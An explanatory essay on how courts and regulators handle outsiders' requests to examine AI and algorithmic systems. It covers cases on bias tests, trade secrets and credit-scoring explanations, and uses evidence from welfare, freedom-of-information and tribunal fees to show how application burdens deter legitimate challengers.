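Beeler did order Workday to give the plaintiffs reports on its own workforce that it had prepared for federal equal opportunity agencies. Workday uses the same AI tools as its customers, so the reports may show whether it knew about demographic disparities. The plaintiffs still cannot see what Workday prepared for its lawyers.

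Maatman and colleagues, who write for employers, advise companies to put bias testing under the direction of legal counsel. There is a decent argument for the privilege, since a company that had to give its opponents every unflattering test might stop testing. But the ruling gives companies a reason to keep their most informative tests from everyone else. A law requiring companies to file bias tests with a regulator would weaken that incentive, because Beeler's reasoning depended partly on Workday not having filed its tests with one.

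### Seven advantages and a three-step test

Cen and colleagues studied how companies and governments resist requests like these. Some argue that the software is irrelevant because a human made the decision. In *Mehrara v. Canada* (2024), a visa applicant wanted records from Chinook, a tool that arranges applicants' details for immigration officers. The court treated Chinook as an organisational aid, so it saw no need to release officers' working notes. The government had deleted the Chinook spreadsheets, as it did every day.

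The same argument backfired on UnitedHealth, an American insurer, which said that its nH Predict model only guided decisions about care after a hospital stay. Its policies promised that physicians would make those decisions, so patients' families could start a claim for breach of contract without proving what was inside the model.

Other companies argue that a request threatens trade secrets or users' privacy, or is too much work. All of these objections came up in *The New York Times*' copyright suit against OpenAI and Microsoft, which shows how hard searching the evidence can be even for a rich claimant with access. OpenAI let the news organisations search its training data on two virtual machines. After they had spent more than 150 hours searching, results on one machine were deleted, and each side blamed the other. The plaintiffs then sent OpenAI almost 500 million requests to admit facts,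 which OpenAI said it would be unreasonable to have to answer. The court settled on searches for web addresses and sequences of six words, which can miss articles paraphrased or republished elsewhere.

From such cases the paper identifies seven things that a company usually has and a challenger lacks:

- the model
- the data used to train and test it
- documentation of how the company designed it
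- logs of how it behaves in use
- expertise
- computing power
- infrastructure, meaning the tools for building and analysing such systems

Arguments about access usually focus on the first four. The paper's point about expertise deserves more attention, because an expert can turn a vague suspicion into a specific request, as Adams did for Pickett. The paper also argues that one form of access can often replace another. For example, a company might protect its source code by offering internal test results and supervised testing instead.

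The authors propose a test in three steps for judges who have to decide such requests:

1. **Is more access necessary and useful?** The request fails if the challenger can already prove the claim, or could not prove it even with everything the company has.
2. **Is the request proportionate?** The judge divides what it would cost the challenger to recreate the requested access by the company's expected loss from granting it. The result must be at least as high as the same ratio for the minimum access needed to reproduce the alleged harm.
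3. **Is there a safer alternative?** The company can offer other access or safeguards if they serve the challenger's purpose equally well and do not lower the ratio.

Suppose a rejected job applicant asks for a hiring model and its training records. Recreating them would cost her $10 million, and the company's expected loss from disclosing them is $2 million, a ratio of 5. The minimum she needs to reproduce her rejection would cost $1 million to recreate, and the company's expected loss would be $100,000, a ratio of 10, so her request fails. If she asked only for the model's test results, which would cost her $3 million to recreate and carry an expected loss of $200,000, the ratio would be 15 and her request would pass.

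The test guarantees a challenger who passes the first step at least the minimum access, even if the company claims confidentiality. A company that wants total secrecy can instead accept an adverse inference, which allows the court to assume that the missing evidence would have hurt the company's case.

The formula's numbers are its weak point. The company knows best what a leak would cost, and it has reason to exaggerate. The cost of recreating something is also a poor measure of how useful it is as evidence. The formula ignores what the challenger stands to lose, so a murder defendant and a customer disputing a phone bill would get the same answer if their figures matched. The first step also brings back part of the circularity, because the judge has to guess whether material the challenger has never seen would prove the claim.

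### Handing the secret to a judge

The EU's highest court has dealt with the problem more directly, in a case about a woman who was refused a €10-a-month phone contract. The mobile operator turned her down after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The explanation she received suggested that her credit was very good, which could not explain the refusal.

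An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the company had not explained enough. The company supplied nothing more, yet the city of Vienna, responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had complied. The woman sued again. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed the formula, the values assigned to her and, to check their accuracy, a list of other people's scores. The company claimed trade secrecy, and the list would have exposed other people's data.

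The EU judges ruled that the disputed material must go to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied access whenever it would compromise a business secret. The judges held that a country cannot decide this in advance, because the authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case.

This removes the hardest part of the burden for the person asking. She does not have to guess what is in the file or prove that she needs a particular document before someone examines the company's claim. When the company objects, it must hand the file over. The person who decides can read the material, so a vague description of the secret should no longer be enough for the company to win.

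She may still see very little of it. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that she has a right to a clear explanation of how the company used her data, and that giving her the full algorithm would be neither necessary nor sufficient. It might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This right, like the similar one in the EU AI Act, suits someone who wants to contest one decision, but it would not have given Pickett's expert what he needed to look for programming errors.

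The arrangement also depends on an official who can understand the material. Several validation studies missed FST's flaw, which outsiders with a reason to doubt the program found by reading its code. A data protection authority has no such reason and may not have a programmer available. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access and protecting trade* predicts further questions about when and how companies should hand over material, and more work for the authorities.

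The right covers only people whose own data the system processed, and the ruling concerned fully automated decisions. A journalist or safety group could not use the right to examine a credit model in general. The judgment came more than five years after the Austrian court had ruled in favour of the woman in Vienna, and it sent the case back to another court to decide what she could see.

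## Do burdens screen out the wrong people?

Requiring outsiders to justify a request for access is meant to deter people with frivolous or dishonest reasons, but it can also deter people with good ones. People can read and dispute a refusal letter, but there is no record when a challenger never applies, a tester drops a project for fear of having their account closed, or an evaluator softens a report to keep an invitation.

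### When effort is a good test

Economists call long waits, travel and form-filling "ordeals" when people must go through them to get a benefit, as Eyal and Herlitz explain. The idea that ordeals can be useful comes from Nichols and Zeckhauser's 1982 paper on welfare payments, *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients*. Suppose one person would gain 100 units of well-being from a payment and another only 10, and the welfare office cannot tell them apart. If applying reduces each person's well-being by 11 units, the first person applies and gains 89 overall, while the second would lose by applying and so does not. This sorts the two without the office having to examine either, although the effort of applying does nobody any good in itself.

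Nichols and Zeckhauser added the condition that the restrictions must burden impostors substantially more than the intended recipients. Even then, they expected any workable set of restrictions to let in some impostors and shut out some of the right people. They gave the example of a little girl with viral encephalitis who preferred to be at home, but Medicaid, the American health programme for poor people, would pay for her care only if she stayed in hospital. They thought the rule might still be sensible on average, because most very ill patients want to be in hospital. President Reagan had the rule waived for her, which few patients in her position could have expected.

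Requests to examine an AI system fit this theory badly. A welfare payment benefits the person who applies for it, so the effort they will make is a rough guide to how much they need it. But a campaign group that finds a flaw in a hiring model mainly benefits job applicants, who do not pay for the group's paperwork, while a rival firm that learns how a competitor trains its models keeps the whole benefit. Suppose an application costs $40,000 in lawyers, staff time and secure storage. That is more than an eighth of the yearly budget of a group with $300,000, but a small research expense for a large rival. The burden favors the rival because it is richer and has more to gain, and neither fact makes its request legitimate.

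Some burdens are much better at screening out the wrong people. An honest researcher loses little by naming her funders, stating her purpose in advance and promising to publish the results, while a company that wants a competitor's secrets has reason to avoid all three. The EU's vetted researcher scheme includes these requirements, but it also requires strong data security and a precise justification for requesting data the applicant has never seen. Those two are hardest to meet for people without technical staff or lawyers.

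### One thousand possible applicants

Suppose that 1,000 outsiders might ask for the test results behind an AI system. Of these, 800 are legitimate challengers, and 200 want to copy the company's methods or waste its time. The paperwork deters half of the legitimate challengers and three quarters of the others, so it deters a larger share of the people it should stop. That leaves 400 legitimate applications and 50 others. The reviewer refuses 40% of the legitimate applications and 90% of the rest, and so admits 240 legitimate challengers and 5 others.

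Of 450 applications, 245 succeed, and 98% of the people admitted are legitimate. But the scheme keeps out 560 of the 800 legitimate challengers, or 70%. Of those 560, the reviewer refuses 160 and the other 400 never apply, so someone who studied every refusal would still miss more than two thirds of the legitimate challengers kept out.

An approval rate cannot show this because it depends on the mix of people who apply and how the reviewer treats them, not on how many people stay away. The table compares the scheme with one that has no paperwork and one whose heavier paperwork deters 80% of legitimate challengers and 90% of the others. The reviewer behaves the same way in all three.

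| | No paperwork | Paperwork | Heavier paperwork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate applications | 800 | 400 | 160 |
| Other applications | 200 | 50 | 20 |
| Legitimate challengers admitted | 480 | 240 | 96 |
| Others admitted | 20 | 5 | 2 |
| Approval rate | 50% | 54% | 54% |
| Share of those admitted who are legitimate | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| Legitimate challengers lost | 40% | 70% | 88% |

The heavier paperwork produces the same approval rate as the lighter version but admits 144 fewer legitimate challengers. Compared with no paperwork, the lighter version keeps out 15 more abusive applicants and 240 more legitimate ones, or 16 legitimate challengers for each abuser. That ratio depends heavily on the reviewer, and would fall to about three to one if the reviewer were easier to fool and approved half of the abusive applications.

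### What happened when burdens changed

The numbers in the example are invented, but researchers have measured what happens elsewhere when applying becomes harder or easier. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, studied the closure of 118 US Social Security Administration offices, where staff help people apply for disability benefits but do not make the medical decisions. They compared areas that lost their nearest office with areas whose office closed more than two years later. Applications fell by 10% and the number of recipients fell by 16%, so the closures mostly discouraged people who would have qualified. The effect lasted at least two years. Applications fell by 14% among people who had not finished high school and by 5% among college graduates.

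Applications fell most, by 34%, among people whom examiners would first have refused and then approved on appeal, compared with 3% among the most severely disabled. The effects would probably not be the same size for AI audits, since few people who want to examine an AI model are as ill or as poor as disability applicants, but the pattern may be similar. A charity that does serious research but is not a university also has a good but arguable claim, and it may give up when the process gets harder.

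Deshpande and Li say that a programme's targeting improves if the approval rate rises when applying becomes harder. The rate fell in their study, a fair warning that targeting had worsened, but they could see the fall only because they had figures from before and after the closures. By the same measure, the paperwork in the invented example improves targeting, because the approval rate rises from 50% to 54%. Deshpande and Li also estimated the closures' costs and benefits to society. Under the government's own standard of disability, the costs were 5.4 times the savings, but if only the most severely disabled people counted as deserving, the benefits exceeded the costs. People would disagree about an AI access scheme in the same way, depending on whether they count journalists and campaigners as legitimate.

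An experiment on food assistance gives ordeals more support. In *Take-Up and Targeting*, Finkelstein and Notowidigdo (2019) randomly divided about 30,000 elderly people in Pennsylvania into three groups. All were probably eligible for help buying food but had not enrolled. One group got no help, another got letters explaining that they probably qualified, and the third got the letters and an offer of help by phone with the application. Nine months later, 6%, 11% and 18% had enrolled. About 75% of applications succeeded in each group, so the approval rate did not show that help could triple enrolment.

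The people who enrolled because of the letters or the phone help had higher incomes and better health than those who enrolled without them. The barriers had mainly discouraged people who needed the money less, as Nichols and Zeckhauser would predict. A defender of paperwork could argue that a researcher with an important question about an AI system will also persist. This is plausible when two researchers have similar resources, but between a charity and a rival firm, persistence may only show which has more money. The experiment also has a gap, because about 70% of the people who got letters never called, and they were needier than those who did.

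Ireland's experience with freedom of information is closer to AI audits because the applicants wanted documents. From July 2003 the government charged €15 for a request for non-personal information, €75 for an internal review of a refusal and €150 for an appeal to the information commissioner. The commissioner, Emily O'Reilly, collected monthly figures from 37 public bodies for her *Review of the Operation of the Freedom of Information (Amendment) Act 2003* (2004). Between the first quarter of 2003 and the first quarter of 2004, requests for non-personal information fell by 75%. Journalists' requests fell by 83% and those from businesses by 53%.

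These figures exaggerate the effect, because people had rushed to file in early 2003, before the government narrowed the law. But non-personal requests still fell by two thirds between the last three months of 2002 and the same months of 2003, while requests for personal information, which remained free, stayed at about the same level. The share of requests granted in full rose, as O'Reilly had expected, because public bodies refuse non-personal requests more often and there were now fewer of them. Taken alone, that rise could be mistaken for a sign that the government was becoming more open.

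The change in the law may explain part of the fall, but surprisingly many journalists gave up over a fee worth less than an hour or two of their time. Businesses gave up less often, as we would expect if fees matter less to people with a commercial interest. An AI regulator that added a small charge to keep out time-wasters could deter journalists more than it deters AI companies' competitors.

British employment tribunals offer a test of whether costs keep out weak cases. From July 2013 the government charged fees to bring a claim against an employer, partly to discourage claims without merit. The fees came to £1,200 for many types of case that went to a hearing. Hearing a challenge by the trade union UNISON in 2017, the UK Supreme Court noted that claims had fallen by 66–70% in the long term and that low-value claims had fallen most. The success rate was consistently lower than before the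 fees, according to Mondaq's *Supreme Court Quashes Employment Tribunal Fees*. If the fees had filtered out weak claims, a larger share of the remaining ones should have succeeded. Employers may have settled more of the strong claims early, so this does not prove that the fees mainly stopped good ones, but it is poor support for the idea that people with good cases will pay.

Campaign groups that contest EU environmental decisions are the closest match for groups that would contest an AI safety decision. They can ask the institution that made a decision to review it, without having to meet the *Plaumann* test. Before a reform in 2021, they could do this only for decisions about individual cases. *The 'Aarhus Action for Annulment' or 'Climate Change Litigation Beyond Plaumann?'* (Dukarm) counts 127 requests to the Commission from 2006 to 18 February 2026, 79 of them after the reform. Requests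 rose from roughly three a year to 18 a year. The old rule had probably kept many challenges away, though the Commission may also have made more decisions that groups wanted to contest.

The Commission has rejected all 22 requests about climate policy since the reform, eight of them after considering the arguments. It judges challenges to its own acts and engages only with arguments substantial enough to raise "serious doubts". These rejections may have been correct, and without a comparison group the counts are weaker evidence than the Pennsylvania experiment. Groups may also apply even when they expect to lose, because they can then challenge the Commission's reply in the EU's General Court.

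Individuals have a harder time because they must show that a decision affects them directly, or gather 4,000 supporters from at least five countries, with at least 250 from each. They also need a lawyer or an established group to represent them. Two Sami reindeer-herding communities joined a campaign group's request about raw materials projects in Sweden, saying the projects threatened their grazing lands. The Commission checked whether the campaign group qualified but not whether the communities did. No individual has yet taken this route to court.

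### The case for keeping a burden

Without entry requirements, a reviewer may receive more applications than it can handle. In the invented example, the paperwork cuts the number from 1,000 to 450. If the reviewer could handle only 450 a year, abolishing the paperwork would leave 550 people waiting at the end of the first year, and a long wait is an ordeal too. Deshpande and Li attribute 54% of the fall in disability applications to crowding at the offices that stayed open, and only 4% to longer drives. Applications also fell by almost 5% in neighbouring areas that had not lost their nearest office. So a regulator that drops a form without hiring staff may discourage the same people by making them wait longer. But heavy paperwork does not guarantee a short wait, since the EU's vetted researcher scheme has been slow despite receiving few applications.

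The argument about competitors justifies a narrower burden than companies often ask for. A rival can fill in a long form or pay a consultant to do it, so a rule that targets commercial interests does more to keep it out. The defence in the New Jersey DNA case proposed such a rule, which would have barred anyone with an interest in competing software from seeing the code. Even this rule has a drawback, because a competitor may have the expertise to notice a flaw and a good reason to report it.

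The best argument for a burden is that a regulator can later approve a researcher it wrongly refused, but it cannot take back information it wrongly released, such as a model's weights. In the invented example, the paperwork is worthwhile only if one wrongful admission does more than roughly 16 times as much harm as the loss of one legitimate challenger, leaving aside the reviewer's time. That is easy to believe of model weights or instructions for defeating a safety filter, but hard to believe of a summary of bias tests.

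Refusals can be irreversible too. A study of an election is of little use after the vote, and the people the office closures discouraged had not returned two years later.

### Comparing the remedies

The arithmetic suggests a first remedy: make the burden rise with the sensitivity of the material. Anyone could read a summary of an audit without giving a reason, a researcher who wanted test logs would have to explain why, and someone who wanted model weights would need strong security as well. The EU already treats public and non-public platform data differently. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as sensitive, because a company has reason to put everything in the top category. The company should have to justify its choice of category to someone else, preferably before anyone applies, so that applicants know which requirements they must meet.

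Help with applications reaches people who would otherwise never apply. Suppose an adviser cuts the share of legitimate challengers deterred by the paperwork from half to a quarter. Some dishonest applicants use the adviser too, so the share of dishonest applicants deterred falls from 75% to 60%. The same reviewer would then admit 360 legitimate challengers and 8 dishonest applicants, up from 240 and 5.

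In Pennsylvania, letters and phone help together cost about $60 for each extra person enrolled. Helping someone apply for sensitive AI data would cost far more, because the adviser would need to know data protection law and computer security. But many small groups could share one adviser and one secure place to analyse the data. Funding this help is probably a better use of money than granting case-by-case exemptions. British ministers could waive tribunal fees in exceptional circumstances, and the UK Supreme Court noted that they did so 31 times in a year with 86,130 claims.

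An independent decision-maker, written reasons and an appeal mainly help people who have already applied. In the example, these reforms could help at most the 160 legitimate challengers whom the reviewer refused, unless the prospect of a fair decision also led more people to apply. That effect could be significant, because Finkelstein and Notowidigdo found signs that people underestimate the benefits of applying. If better decisions halved the refusal rate for legitimate applications, and the adviser stayed, the reviewer would admit 480 legitimate challengers and 8 others. Abolishing the paperwork would also admit 480 legitimate challengers, but it would admit 20 others and give the reviewer 1,000 files to read instead of 680.

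Independence matters most when the reviewer would otherwise judge its own work, as the Commission does with environmental requests and AI companies do when they choose evaluators. An appeal is worth little if people cannot afford it or the judge has little power to review the decision. After Ireland introduced its fees, the share of decisions that went to internal review fell from 13.5% to 7%. According to EU Monitor, the 2021 EU reform tried to avoid this problem by stating that environmental court cases should not be prohibitively expensive and that EU institutions should claim only reasonable costs. But groups bringing these cases cannot raise new arguments in court, and where the Commission has made a complex assessment, they must show that it was implausible.

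Penalties for misuse come closest to meeting Nichols and Zeckhauser's condition, because honest researchers do not expect to incur them. A regulator could ask for less proof at the start if it could fine people who leaked data, ban them from future access or take them to court. This would not stop untraceable spies or leaks too harmful for a fine to repair, so it suits identifiable institutions and moderately sensitive material. The penalties should apply only to deliberate misuse, because an automatic penalty for any slip, like the one proposed in the DNA case, deters careful applicants as well as dishonest ones.

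### Counting the people who never apply

To measure deterrence, a regulator needs to know who considered applying. The simplest method is to require a free, one-page notice of interest before the full application. Britain similarly required workers to notify the conciliation service Acas before they went to a tribunal. Acas commissioned a survey of people who had gone no further, and the government used it to estimate that about 8,000 of the 83,000 who notified Acas in a year had given up because they could not afford the fees. Ministers said it was unclear what people meant by "could not afford". A regulator's survey should therefore also ask about budgets, staff and how long the application would take.

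An AI access scheme could publish the number of notices, completed applications, withdrawals, refusals and successful appeals, by organisation type and budget size. A panel could judge a random sample of the abandoned notices, without knowing who sent them, to estimate how many came from legitimate challengers. In 2025, 103 researchers told the Irish media regulator that they planned to apply for platform data. The regulator could start by asking them what they did next.

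It is harder to establish what caused the numbers than to collect them. A regulator could offer an adviser to a random half of the people who send a notice, as in Pennsylvania, or introduce a new form in some countries before others and compare them, as Deshpande and Li did with the office closures. It would also need to record how often approved applicants misuse what they receive. Without that figure, the regulator could measure how many good challengers the burden keeps out, but not how much abuse it prevents.
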